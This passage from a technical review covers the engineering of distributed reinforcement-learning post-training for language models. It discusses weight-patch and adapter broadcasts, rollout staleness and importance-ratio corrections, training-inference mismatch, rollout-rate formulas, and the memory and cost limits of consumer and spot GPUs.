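Patches also take time and memory to prepare. Peng and colleagues point out that the trainer usually needs a complete copy of the old weights to compare with the new ones. Training and inference software also divide and arrange the weights differently, so each position in the trainer's memory has to be converted to the matching position in the worker's. Instead of storing the old weights, their system recomputes them by reversing the last Adam update, using values the optimizer already keeps. On connections of 0.1 to 10 gigabits per second between clusters, it was up to 3.2 times as fast as PULSE.

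Their patches for a 30-billion-parameter model were 2.5 to 2.9 GB, compared with about 44.5 GB for a full copy. That is a 16-fold reduction, far from a hundredfold. A formula from Hu and colleagues shows how strongly the saving depends on the share of changed weights, ρ. If each changed weight costs two bytes for its value and four for its position, a patch is smaller than a full copy by a factor of

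$$X = \frac{2}{\rho\,(2 + 4)} = \frac{1}{3\rho}$$

This gives 54 at 0.62% and only 17 at 2%. More compact positions and compressed values raise the first figure to about 100.

Hu and colleagues use such patches in SparseRL-Sync, which works on the same principle as PULSESync but targets larger models in data centres. They tested a 106-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, half for training and half for rollouts. With the cluster's fast network mode switched off, sending patches instead of full copies cut the broadcast time from 45.6 to 2.26 seconds. In a separate run of 500 training steps with a 30-billion-parameter model, the average reward was practically the same as with full copies.

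Even the slower network in that test carried about 180 gigabits per second per machine, several hundred times as much as grail's connection. For a 671-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues estimate that a full copy is 1,342 GB and an uncompressed patch is 31 GB. At 400 megabits per second, the full copy would take seven and a half hours to send and the patch about ten minutes. Patches could therefore make it practical to keep remote workers up to date with very large models, if the workers have enough memory to run them.

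### Low-rank adapters

A trainer can also shrink the broadcast by training fewer weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights W and adds the product of two narrow matrices, so a layer uses W + sBA, where s is a fixed scale. The rank r is the number of columns in B and rows in A. Only A and B, together called the adapter, change during training, so the workers download the original model once and then receive only new versions of the adapter.

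Adapters aren't necessarily smaller than patches. Li and colleagues sent a 139.5 MB adapter after each update, which is about the size of a patch for a full model with 7 billion parameters. Their adapter had rank 64 and was for a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. A lower rank makes the adapter proportionally smaller but limits what it can learn. Very low ranks are enough for some reinforcement learning tasks, but the developer doesn't know in advance what rank a task needs.

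Patching the adapter saves little. Li and colleagues applied SparseRL-Sync to a rank-64 adapter for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and found that about 61% of its values changed at each update, so the patch was only 16% smaller than the whole adapter. The likely reason is their learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the rate in the full-model measurements and high enough for one update to change most small weights. Hu and colleagues send adapters whole because nearly every value changes.

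Li and colleagues therefore developed HiLo, which sends compressed gradients instead of weights. The trainer approximates the adapter's gradient with a few narrow matrices and saves the approximation error to add to the next gradient. It updates its own adapter with the approximation and sends the same matrices to the workers. Each worker keeps a copy of the optimizer's running averages, so it can perform the same update and get the same weights.

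In one setting, HiLo sent 1.6% of the adapter's bytes. On the 62.5-megabit connections, a synchronous update took 16.1 seconds instead of 33.1. Unlike patches, HiLo is an approximation that changes the course of training, so it can reduce accuracy. On a logic puzzle, the model trained with HiLo solved 81.6% of problems in at least one of four attempts, compared with 83.2% with full adapters. On an arithmetic puzzle, it solved 63.7%, compared with 64.0% with full adapters, and a smaller setting that sent 0.78% of the bytes reached 62.5%. With only three runs of each, these differences are too small to show that HiLo reduces accuracy.

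HiLo's requirements are harder for volunteers' machines to meet because each worker has to store more than 550 MB of optimizer data for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and reproduce every update exactly. Li and colleagues confirmed that this works on two GPUs of the same type with the same software, but not on mixed hardware. They also trained with guidance from a larger model, so HiLo's effect on learning with GRPO alone is unknown.

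### Several trainers

Patches and adapters reduce the traffic from a trainer to its workers. If a project spreads the trainer over several sites, the sites have to merge their updates, which is the same problem pretraining has. Rounding doesn't directly reduce the traffic between sites, because the gradients are dense.

Miahi and Belilovsky address this with PULSELoCo, which combines DiLoCo with the rounding test. Each trainer starts from the shared weights θ, takes H optimizer steps and arrives at weights w. It then calculates

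$$s = (\theta - w) + e$$

where e contains what it held back in earlier rounds. For each weight i, it sends s_i only if θ_i and θ_i − s_i have different BF16 values. It sends these entries in FP32 and keeps the rest in e for the next round, so that small changes can add up. The second optimizer then applies the average to the shared weights, as in DiLoCo, with zeros in place of missing entries.

For a 7-billion-parameter model with H = 8, about 5% of the entries passed the test. Each trainer sent 1.77 GB per round after compression, compared with 30.5 GB for DiLoCo and 244 GB for exchanging gradients at each of the eight optimizer steps. In tests on mathematics problems with four models and four trainers, PULSELoCo sometimes learned more slowly at first but ended within the normal variation between DiLoCo runs. The four trainers were GPUs in one machine, so the results support the learning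 method and the data sizes but don't show how PULSELoCo performs over the internet.

H also has to stay small. The rollout workers keep using the last shared weights while each trainer takes its H optimizer steps, so a larger H makes the rollouts staler. The largest stable value was 8 for the Qwen models and 4 for the Llama model. Pretraining has no rollouts to go stale and often uses a much larger H. With H = 138, ordinary DiLoCo would send as little data per optimizer step as PULSELoCo does with H = 8. When several sites share the trainer's work, pretraining may therefore need less bandwidth than reinforcement learning.

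Merging also makes the broadcast to the workers larger. Between one set of shared weights and the next, 4% to 6% of the BF16 values changed, compared with about 1% after a single optimizer step. Under the same assumptions as before (50 seconds of computation between transfers and GPUs busy 90% of the time), PULSELoCo needs about 2.6 gigabits per second between trainers for a 7-billion-parameter model, 13 times what PULSESync needs to supply a rollout worker.

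## How out of date a rollout may be

Smaller broadcasts bring new weights to the workers sooner, but a rollout also takes time to generate and may wait before the trainer uses it. Staleness is the total delay, measured in training steps. If version s of the policy generated a rollout and the trainer uses it to update version n, the rollout's staleness is n − s.

A rollout's staleness depends on whether it is counted in RL steps or optimizer steps. In DeepSeek's run, the workers began each round with the latest weights, so every rollout had a staleness of 0 in RL steps. But the trainer split each round into 16 batches and updated the weights after each one, so the last batch had a staleness of 15 in optimizer steps.

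In DeepSeek's synchronous procedure, generation and training took turns. In one-step asynchronous training, the workers generate the next round while the trainer works on the current one. Both stay busy, but every rollout comes from weights that are one RL step old. Multi-step asynchronous training allows a longer lag, so slow connections and long rollouts don't hold up the trainer. The developer usually sets a maximum staleness, and the trainer discards older rollouts. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) warns that such filters can favour short answers, because long rollouts are more likely to exceed the limit.

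*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the lag into generation staleness, which builds up while a worker generates the rollout, and waiting staleness, which builds up afterwards. GRPO adds to waiting staleness because it can't compute an advantage until the whole group, including the slowest rollout, has a score.

### New weights in the middle of a rollout

Rollouts in the same run can take very different amounts of time. The AI company Reflection trained Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, in an asynchronous run on about 10,500 GPUs. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but roughly one training step in five used a rollout that had taken more than six hours. The trainer produces many new versions of the policy in that time.

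AReaL, an asynchronous system from 2025, switches to new weights immediately. According to *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the worker interrupts generation, discards the KV cache, recomputes it with the new weights and continues the same text. AReaL also keeps staleness below a chosen maximum by limiting how many new rollouts the workers may start. *Relax* (2026) reports that AReaL runs at up to 2.77 times the speed of earlier training, but this speedup doesn't measure how much staleness learning can tolerate.

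Recomputing the cache means processing the whole text again, which takes a lot of compute for long rollouts. In tasks with several turns, Reflection's workers delayed this by keeping the old cache until the policy had finished its current turn. For the rest of that turn, the new weights used attention data from the old ones.

*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Meituan that lets every rollout finish with the weights that started it. The system keeps several versions of the policy running in the cluster at once. It retires the oldest version only after the trainer has received all of that version's rollouts, and the maximum number of versions limits staleness. As a version's rollouts finish, the system moves the remaining ones onto fewer machines by copying their KV caches, and the freed machines load newer weights. This gave up to 2.12 times the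 throughput of synchronous training, with similar learning. Copying caches requires fast links, so a remote worker would probably have to finish its old rollouts itself.

When several versions of the model generate one rollout, its tokens differ in age, so Reflection recorded which version generated each token. Its workers received new weights after every optimizer step, and the tokens were on average five versions old when the trainer used them. The largest part of this lag came from differences between rollouts in the same group.

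### What the probability ratio can correct

The ratio between new and old probabilities, which GRPO already computes, can in principle remove the effect of old weights. Suppose the old policy gave answers A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the new policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The old rollouts contain too few A's. If the trainer multiplies each A by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each B by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, the weighted average matches what the new policy would have produced. In general, for a rollout y with reward r(y),

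$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y)}\,r(y) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y)\,r(y)$$

The correction is exact on average, but it needs the ratio for the whole rollout, which is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Small differences multiply. As a rough model, suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of σ. For a rollout of T tokens, the variance of the product is then

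$$\mathrm{Var}(\rho) = e^{T\sigma^2} - 1$$

With 10,000 tokens and σ = 0.01, the variance is 1.7. At σ = 0.02 it is 54, and at σ = 0.03 it is about 8,100, so a few rollouts with very large weights determine the update. In Beam's run, the logarithms of the two probabilities differed by 0.0085 on average, which is close to the low end of this range. More lag increases σ. Even if successive updates point in unrelated directions, σ² grows in proportion to the number of optimizer steps, so the variance grows exponentially.

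GRPO avoids this explosion by applying a separate ratio to each token. This introduces bias, a systematic error that doesn't average out. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a per-token ratio corrects the probability of the next token but not that of the text before it. Clipping adds more bias, because it removes the tokens on which the two policies differ most. *BAPO* (2025) found that GRPO clipped more tokens as staleness increased, while the policy's choices became less varied and training less stable.

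### When training collapses

*ECHO-2* tested staleness limits by training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. The trainer accepted rollouts up to 3, 4, 6 or 11 training steps old, and each training step contained two optimizer steps. With limits up to 6, reward and accuracy stayed within roughly 5% of the synchronous run, but with a limit of 11, training diverged. The boundary for this set-up was therefore between 12 and 22 optimizer steps. The staleness test in INTELLECT-2 used eight optimizer steps per RL step, so the same limit there represents four times as many updates.

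*GAC* (Xu, Su et al., 2026) reports failures at a shorter lag. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on mathematics with rollouts that were 8, 16 or 32 optimizer steps old. Reward and accuracy collapsed after about 220, 150 and 130 steps respectively and never recovered, while the synchronous run remained stable. ECHO-2's limit is a maximum, so many of its rollouts were fresher, and the two projects used different models and settings. But the run with a lag of 8 also looked healthy for its first 200 steps, so a shorter experiment would not have shown the collapse.

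Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, explain why a limit in steps doesn't transfer from one run to another. The bias in an update depends on how far the weights have moved since the workers generated the rollouts. Each optimizer step moves them by at most a fixed multiple of the learning rate η, so after a lag of d optimizer steps

$$\lVert \mathrm{bias} \rVert \le C\,d\,\eta$$

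where C depends on the model and the optimizer. Twice the lag at half the learning rate gives the same bound. In their experiments with Llama models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, the workers received new weights every S optimizer steps, and the highest stable learning rate was roughly proportional to 1/S. A project that accepts older rollouts may therefore have to make smaller updates, which can cancel some of the time it saves.

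A lower learning rate can also just postpone the failure. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of optimizer steps before the collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. Song and colleagues count a run as stable if it doesn't collapse before the experiment ends, so a run they count as stable might have collapsed later. Developers using a staleness limit need to test it at their own learning rate and for as long as they intend to train.

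### Methods for older rollouts

M2PO, a method designed for old rollouts, limits the average square of the probability ratios in a batch. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) explains that M2PO excludes only the tokens that contribute most to the variance, while ordinary clipping would remove many more. Its developers described a pattern of "prosperity before collapse", in which training without such limits first improves and then fails. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), a competing method, MinPRO, scored an average of 1.4 points higher than M2PO on an 8-billion-parameter model with a larger lag.

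GAC checks whether successive gradients are aligned, which can be a sign that training is about to collapse. In synchronous training, they point in nearly unrelated directions. Xu and colleagues found that with stale rollouts they became strongly aligned before the collapse. This happened around step 180 in the run that failed at step 220, and around step 80 in the one that failed at step 150. When the alignment exceeds a threshold, GAC shrinks the part of the new gradient that is parallel to the previous one. Above a second threshold, it skips the update. Xu and colleagues report results similar to synchronous training even at high staleness. However, low alignment doesn't prove that training is safe because, in the analysis by Song and colleagues, a group of weights can drift steadily in one direction while contributing too little to the gradient for this measure to detect.

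Group-mass capping, a method from He and colleagues, instead limits the average ratio of a group. Suppose four rollouts have whole-rollout ratios of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 3.6, and the cap is 1.2. Their average is 1.5, so the trainer multiplies all four by 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. This reduces the size of the group's update without changing its direction. A method that excludes each rollout above 1.2 would lose the fourth one. In tests on Qwen3 models, group-mass capping performed best among the methods that remained stable at large delays. The theory behind it assumes that the system doesn't filter out late rollouts, an assumption that a strict staleness limit breaks.

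### Different probabilities from the same weights

A ratio can differ from 1 even when the rollout is not stale. Workers use software designed for fast generation, such as vLLM, while the trainer computes gradients with other software. Both load the same weights but may add numbers in a different order or round them at different points. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) gives an example in which one program rounds the intermediate result between two operations to BF16 and the other keeps it in FP32, so their final BF16 results can differ. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to another expert.

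This is called training-inference mismatch. If "train" and "infer" mark the two programs, the full ratio has two factors:

$$\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\mathrm{new}}}{\pi^{\mathrm{infer}}_{\mathrm{old}}} = \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\mathrm{new}}}{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\mathrm{old}}} \times \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{train}}_{\mathrm{old}}}{\pi^{\mathrm{infer}}_{\mathrm{old}}}$$

The factor with "new" and "old" reflects learning since the rollout, and the factor with "train" and "infer" reflects the mismatch. AReaL treats the two factors separately, using a variant of PPO called decoupled PPO. Separating them exactly requires the trainer to have the old weights, which is impractical if many versions of the model contributed to a single rollout.

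*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the full ratio, with the probabilities that the worker recorded during generation. The method ignores every token whose ratio is outside a fixed range, 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs. Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 training steps, while GRPO with this change remained stable. The Chinese company Z.ai used the approach, with one rollout per prompt instead of a group, to train its GLM-5.2 model. The approach has a weakness on untrusted machines, because an operator could report false probabilities.

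The mismatch can be about as large as the effect of staleness. Reflection measured the KL divergence between the workers' and the trainer's probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. It was typically 0.00022 during the run, but 0.000087 just after a restart, when the workers had the current weights. By this measure, about two fifths of the difference did not come from old weights, even though the trainer reused the workers' choice of experts for each token to reduce the mismatch.

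Matching the calculations exactly removes the problem. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) modified both programs to give bit-identical probabilities. After training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model solved 73% of them, compared with 60% for the ordinary BF16 version. The test used four GPUs of the same type, and exact agreement is harder to achieve when volunteers have different hardware.

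*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends the FP16 format, whose finer steps reduce rounding errors. It also points out that even with a corrected gradient, the weights that work best in the training software may not be the best in the inference software that users will run. For remote workers, however, patches save less in FP16 than in BF16.

### How many rollouts per second a run needs

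If a developer knows how much staleness a run can tolerate, the remaining question is how many workers will keep the trainer busy. *ECHO-2* gives a rule for this. Let R be the number of rollouts that the trainer uses per RL step, T_train the time it needs for that step, T_bcast the time for a broadcast, and k the number of RL steps between broadcasts. During one such interval, which lasts kT_train, the trainer uses kR rollouts. If the workers produce nothing useful while the new weights are on their way, they have to generate all of them in the remaining time. The required rate μ, in rollouts per second, is therefore

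$$\mu = \frac{kR}{k\,T_{\mathrm{train}} - T_{\mathrm{bcast}}}$$

INTELLECT-2 used 4,096 rollouts per RL step and took 840 seconds (14 minutes) to broadcast new weights. If training takes 1,320 seconds (22 minutes) per step and the trainer sends new weights after every step, the workers have only 480 seconds to generate rollouts and need to produce 4,096/480 = 8.5 per second. If the trainer sends weights after every second step, the workers have 1,800 seconds to generate 8,192 rollouts, or 4.6 per second.

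| RL steps between broadcasts (k) | Broadcast time | Rollouts needed per second | Maximum staleness in RL steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 840 s | 8.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 840 s | 4.6 | 3 |
| 5 | 840 s | 3.6 | 6 |
| 1 | 8.4 s | 3.1 | 1 |

The last column uses ECHO-2's formula for the worst case,

$$k + \left\lceil \frac{T_{\mathrm{bcast}} + R/\mu}{T_{\mathrm{train}}} \right\rceil - 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Most of the benefit of less frequent broadcasts comes from the change from k = 1 to k = 2. A broadcast that is 100 times shorter, as patches might allow, does better than any of these delays: it needs the fewest rollouts per second and keeps staleness at one RL step.

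The rule can overestimate the required rate, because real workers keep generating with their old weights during a download. If the trainer accepts those rollouts, the minimum rate is R/T_train, or 3.1 rollouts per second, however long the broadcast takes. But R counts only the rollouts that the trainer uses, so discarded rollouts raise the required rate. When *ECHO-2* varied the number of workers, the trainer's idle time fell almost to zero near the predicted number. The system normally adds a 10% reserve.

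### Forwarding weights and renting cheaper chips

ECHO-2 shortens broadcasts by having workers forward the weights to each other. If the trainer can upload 300 megabits per second and each worker can receive 100, the trainer starts three chains of workers. Each worker forwards pieces of the file to the next as they arrive, and begins generating once it has a complete copy. With 30 workers, direct transfers would give each worker only 10 megabits per second, while the chains still deliver 100 to each.

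In a test of ECHO-2 with nine workers, forwarding the weights cut the broadcast from 1,830 to 1,437 seconds and eliminated the trainer's 132-second wait at each step. Forwarding saves more time as the number of workers grows, but it also depends more on other people's connections. When one of eight workers dropped out while forwarding weights, the system temporarily lost 16% of its throughput, compared with 12.5% when one dropped out while generating. It recovered in about five minutes by rebuilding the chain. ECHO-2 checks only the format of submitted rollouts, so its tests don't show how it would cope with dishonest workers.

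*ECHO-2* compares its costs with those of VERL, a widely used training system, running on eight A100 data-centre GPUs. ECHO-2 used four A100s for training and rented RTX 5090 gaming cards for rollouts. Each step took about 8% longer than in the synchronous VERL run, but reaching the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME cost 33% to 36% less. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 35.8 for ECHO-2 and 35.3 for VERL.

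The saving depends on rental prices, which were $3.06 an hour for an A100 from Google Cloud and $0.35 for an RTX 5090 from the marketplace vast.ai. Eight RTX 5090s were just enough to keep the trainer busy in the fault test. With that many, the saving over synchronous VERL would fall to about 20% if the A100s cost half as much, and would disappear if they cost about $0.82 an hour. The comparison counts only GPU rental, not any data transfer charges.

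ECHO-2 had a much smaller advantage in a second comparison, which used a 32-billion-parameter model. Its competitor was Prime-RL, the software behind INTELLECT-2, which already separates rollouts from training. Both systems trained on eight H100 data-centre GPUs. Prime-RL generated rollouts on ten more H100s over a fast local network, while ECHO-2 used 76 RTX 5090s over slower long-distance links. One hundred steps cost $1,914 with Prime-RL and $1,826 with ECHO-2, or 4.6% less. At the stated prices, both totals correspond to a run of about 37 hours, so the difference comes entirely from the hourly rent of the rollout machines. It would disappear if the price of an RTX 5090 rose from 35 to 38 cents an hour.

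## Which models fit on consumer and idle GPUs

The RTX 5090 gaming cards in ECHO-2's tests have 32 GB of memory each, compared with 80 GB on the A100s and H100s used for training. A rollout worker has to fit the whole policy in memory, along with the KV caches of all the rollouts it is generating. This limits the size of the models that cheap hardware can help train.

### The memory budget

Apart from some temporary data, a worker needs

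$$M = N\,b_w + 2\,L\,H\,d\,b_c\,T$$

bytes of memory. The first term is the weights: N parameters at b_w bytes each. The second is the KV cache, where L is the number of layers, H the number of KV heads in each layer, d the number of values in one head's key or value, b_c the bytes per value, and T the number of tokens that all current rollouts hold together. The 2 is there because the cache has both keys and values.

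The model card of Qwen's *QwQ-32B* lists 32.5 billion parameters, 64 layers and 8 KV heads. In BF16, the weights take 65 GB. With a head dimension of 128, each token adds 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes to the KV cache, so a rollout of 32,768 tokens needs 8.6 GB. An 80 GB card can therefore hold the model and one rollout of that length.

A trainer needs far more memory than a rollout worker because, besides the BF16 weights, it stores a gradient for every weight, an FP32 master copy of the weights and Adam's two running averages. With BF16 gradients, this comes to 2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per parameter, or 520 GB for the same model, not counting intermediate results. Even an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 131 GB for training, more than any single card discussed here has, while a rollout worker needs only 16.4 GB to hold the model's weights.

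The cache's size depends on the model's design as well as its parameter count. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and needs 4.8 GB of cache for a full-length rollout. Qwen3.8-27B, which Qwen released in August 2026, has more than three times as many parameters but needs less than half as much cache. Only 16 of its 64 layers store keys and values for every token, with 4 KV heads of dimension 256. The other 48 each keep a fixed-size summary, and together these take roughly 0.1 GB per rollout.

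The table shows how many rollouts of 32,768 tokens fit in GPU memory alongside the weights, with the cache in BF16. A dash means the weights alone are too large. Four-bit formats also store scale factors, so the table counts 4.5 bits per weight for them. It treats a gigabyte as a billion bytes, but most cards hold about 7% more than that, which leaves room for temporary data.

| Model and weight format | Weights | Cache per rollout | 24 GB card | 32 GB card | 80 GB card |
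|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BF16 | 16.4 GB | 4.8 GB | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| QwQ-32B, BF16 | 65 GB | 8.6 GB | – | – | 1 |
| QwQ-32B, FP8 | 32.5 GB | 8.6 GB | – | – | 5 |
| QwQ-32B, 4-bit | 18.3 GB | 8.6 GB | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, BF16 | 54 GB | 2.2 GB | – | – | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, FP8 | 27 GB | 2.2 GB | – | 2 | 23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 4-bit | 15.2 GB | 2.2 GB | 3 | 7 | 28 |
| Beam (501 billion parameters), BF16 | 1,002 GB | not estimated | 42 cards for the weights | 32 cards for the weights | 13 cards for the weights |
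| Beam, 4-bit | 282 GB | not estimated | 12 cards for the weights | 9 cards for the weights | 4 cards for the weights |

Shorter rollouts need proportionally less cache. At ECHO-2's limit of 8,192 tokens, a 32 GB card has room for 12 rollouts from the 8-billion-parameter model.

### Why inactive experts still take up memory

Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token uses only part of it. DeepSeek-R1, another such model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. This reduces computation, but the worker still has to store every expert because the next token may need different ones.

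If a layer has 256 experts and each token uses 8 of them at random, a batch of 64 rollouts would use about 87% of the experts in a single decoding step, and a single rollout would use nearly all of them within 200 tokens. A worker could keep the experts in the computer's main memory and copy them to the GPU when needed. At 64 gigabytes per second, the nominal speed of a fast expansion slot, copying 37 billion one-byte parameters takes almost 0.6 seconds. If this were repeated for every token, a rollout of 30,000 tokens could take nearly five hours.

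### Why small batches waste a card

A model that barely fits also runs inefficiently, because few rollouts share each read of the weights. When the 8-billion-parameter model generates only one full-length rollout, weights make up 77% of the data the card reads.

Memory limits how many rollouts can share that cost. Let W be the size of the weights, K the average cache per rollout, M the card's memory and β its bandwidth. A full card holds (M − W)/K rollouts and reads all its memory in M/β seconds, so it generates at most

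$$\frac{(M-W)/K}{M/\beta} = \frac{\beta}{K}\left(1-\frac{W}{M}\right)$$

tokens per second. For the 8-billion-parameter model in BF16, the factor in brackets is 0.32 on a 24 GB card, 0.49 on a 32 GB card and 0.80 on an 80 GB card.

This reduces the price advantage of small cards. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compares the BI-V150, a 32 GB card from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX, with an 80 GB Nvidia H800. The BI-V150 has a memory bandwidth of 800 GB per second and costs $0.22 an hour, while the H800 has 3,350 GB per second and costs $2.00 an hour. The BI-V150 therefore has 2.2 times as much bandwidth per dollar, but by the formula it generates only about 1.3 times as many tokens per dollar.

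The formula gives an upper limit because it doesn't account for arithmetic or software. In the same paper's measurements at a fixed batch size, the BI-V150 was faster on short texts than a Huawei card with more than twice its bandwidth.

### Lower-precision weights

Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. *FP8-RL* and similar systems use one byte per weight, which halves the memory for weights and the time to read them. By the formula, FP8 weights would roughly double the 8-billion-parameter model's speed on a full 24 GB card, but increase it by only 53% on a 32 GB card and 13% on an 80 GB card. *AIS* (2026), which presents a training method for quantized rollouts, notes that an H100 can multiply matrices up to twice as fast in FP8 as in BF16.

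Storing weights in fewer bits makes the policy less precise. Leaving scale factors aside, BF16 rounds the value 2.4 to about 2.406, the common FP8 format rounds it to 2.5, and the 4-bit format NVFP4 rounds it to 2. The trainer updates the weights θ, but the worker generates with their rounded version Q(θ), which gives every token a slightly different probability. This adds to the training-inference mismatch described earlier and can lead a validator to reject honest work.

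*FP8-RL* (2026) describes a system that rounds the new weights to FP8 after each RL step and loads them into the inference software, which also rounds the intermediate values (activations) during generation. The system can store the KV cache in FP8 too, which would shrink the cache for a full-length QwQ-32B rollout from 8 GiB to 4 GiB. The trainer keeps its full-precision weights and uses probability ratios to correct for the difference between its model and the rounded one.

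Four-bit formats are much riskier than FP8. *QUADS* (2026) compared NVFP4 and BF16 rollouts on a mixture-of-experts model, using a BF16 trainer for both. The NVFP4 run's reward peaked near step 150 and then collapsed, while the BF16 run continued to improve. The gap between the worker's and the trainer's log-probabilities grew too large for ratios to correct. According to *QUADS*, developers can often control the smaller FP8 mismatch by capping the ratios or by using FP8 in the trainer too.

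That test rounded both weights and activations to four bits. A worker could save almost as much memory by storing 4-bit weights and calculating in BF16, which should cause smaller errors. The collapse doesn't show that this would fail, but the 4-bit rows in the table show only that the models fit in memory, not that they learn. Speculative decoding with a low-precision draft avoids the bias, but the worker then needs memory for both the draft and the original model.

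### Splitting one model over several machines

Several cards can together hold a model too large for any one of them. In pipeline parallelism, each card stores a consecutive block of layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the next card. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this with volunteers' GPUs, and ECHO-2 used that system to run its rollout workers.

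For each token, the results have to pass through every stage, and the chosen token then has to return to the first stage before the next one can start. If there are s stages and each transfer takes r seconds, a token takes

$$t = T_{\mathrm{comp}} + s\,r$$

where T_comp is the total computing time. Take Qwen3.8-27B in BF16 on two RTX 5090s. Reading its 54 GB of weights at about 1.8 terabytes per second takes 30 milliseconds. If each transfer takes 20 milliseconds, the time per token rises to 70, and a rollout of 30,000 tokens takes 35 minutes instead of 15.

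More bandwidth barely helps a single rollout, because the results transferred for each token are only about 10 kilobytes. Batching spreads the transfer delay over more rollouts, but the two cards have only 10 GB left for caches, enough for four full-length rollouts. Those four rollouts would produce about 57 tokens per second in total, compared with 133 if the transfers took no time.

Parallax therefore tries to use few stages. It keeps each copy of the model within one region and chooses the number of copies k that maximises

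$$Z(k) = \frac{k^{\alpha}}{T_{\mathrm{comp}} + \dfrac{s_k}{k}\,r}$$

where s_k is the smallest total number of stages that k copies need and α sets how much weight the system gives to extra copies. When a request arrives, Parallax picks the fastest chain of machines that covers every layer in order, using delay measurements that the machines update every one or two seconds.

Tong and colleagues report 1.58 times the throughput of earlier decentralized systems, on average, for models of up to tens of billions of parameters. This comparison doesn't show how much slower a split model is than one in a data centre. Even their slowest links carried hundreds of megabytes per second, much faster than a typical home connection.

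In BF16, QwQ-32B needs at least three RTX 5090s, because its weights are slightly larger than the nominal memory of two. In a test with this model, ECHO-2 used 76 of these cards to keep pace with ten H100s. At about 1.8 terabytes per second per 5090 and 3.35 per H100, the 5090s had about four times the total memory bandwidth for the same work. Network delays, small batches and time spent downloading weights could all have contributed to this difference, but the test doesn't separate their effects.

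### Leaving long rollouts to larger cards

A pool of unequal cards can also divide the rollouts by length. Nobody knows in advance how long a rollout will be, so CadenceRL, a system by Li, Nie and colleagues, moves rollouts while they are in progress. When a worker runs low on cache memory, the system moves its longest rollout to a queue. It then places waiting rollouts, shortest first, on the worker where each would leave the least free memory. Short rollouts therefore fill the gaps on nearly full workers, and longer ones go to workers with more room.

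Once a policy version has no new prompts, CadenceRL gathers the remaining long rollouts on the cards best suited to them, so the other cards can load newer weights. In one trace, a rollout of about 16,000 tokens spent more than half its time waiting, but still finished sooner than under two competing systems because it shared its card with fewer other rollouts when it ran.

On mixed pools, CadenceRL raised throughput by up to 48% over the strongest competitor and took up to 64% less time to finish 95% of rollouts. Adding H800s to the pool made long rollouts finish sooner but reduced tokens per dollar. Rewards were similar to the other systems' over 30 training iterations, but that is too few iterations to rule out the late collapses described in the previous section.

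Even between data-centre clusters joined by a 20-gigabit link, the tested system sent the text instead of the cache, and the new card rebuilt the cache through prefill. Remote workers would have to do the same. For the 8-billion-parameter model, 16,000 tokens take up 64 kilobytes as text and 2.4 gigabytes as cache. Prefilling them needs about 2.6 × 10^14 operations, which takes a few seconds on a card that sustains 10^14 per second. The new card must already have the right version of the policy.

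### What interruptions cost

Idle machines are cheap because their owners can take them back. Spot GPUs are spare data-centre capacity that the provider can withdraw, and *Spotlight* (2026) puts their price 71.5% below that of reserved GPUs. At this discount, reserved GPUs become cheaper only if interruptions waste more than 71.5% of the paid time. Spot GPUs tend to be scattered across machines with slow links between them, so they suit rollouts better than training.

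How much they waste depends on the length of the rollouts. If interruptions come at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and each one destroys the unfinished rollout, the average time to complete a rollout that needs t hours of uninterrupted work is

$$\frac{e^{\lambda t}-1}{\lambda}$$

With one interruption every four hours, a 30-minute rollout takes 32 minutes on average, but a six-hour rollout takes about 14 hours. Saving the text regularly avoids most of this loss, because another worker can prefill the saved text and continue from it. That worker may first have to download the policy, which takes about five and a half minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model at 400 megabits per second.

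In ECHO-2's fault test with eight workers, replacing one that dropped out while generating took four minutes, and the share of time the trainer sat idle rose by 1.9 percentage points. When a worker slowed to half speed, throughput fell by 6.8%. ECHO-2 makes no claim about the effect of losing half the workers at once, which could easily happen with volunteers in one time zone.

### Sizes in use

Models of up to 8 billion parameters should fit on 24 GB cards, based on the memory calculation. An 8-billion-parameter model in BF16 would have to generate long rollouts one at a time, so a 4-billion-parameter model or FP8 weights would make better use of the card.

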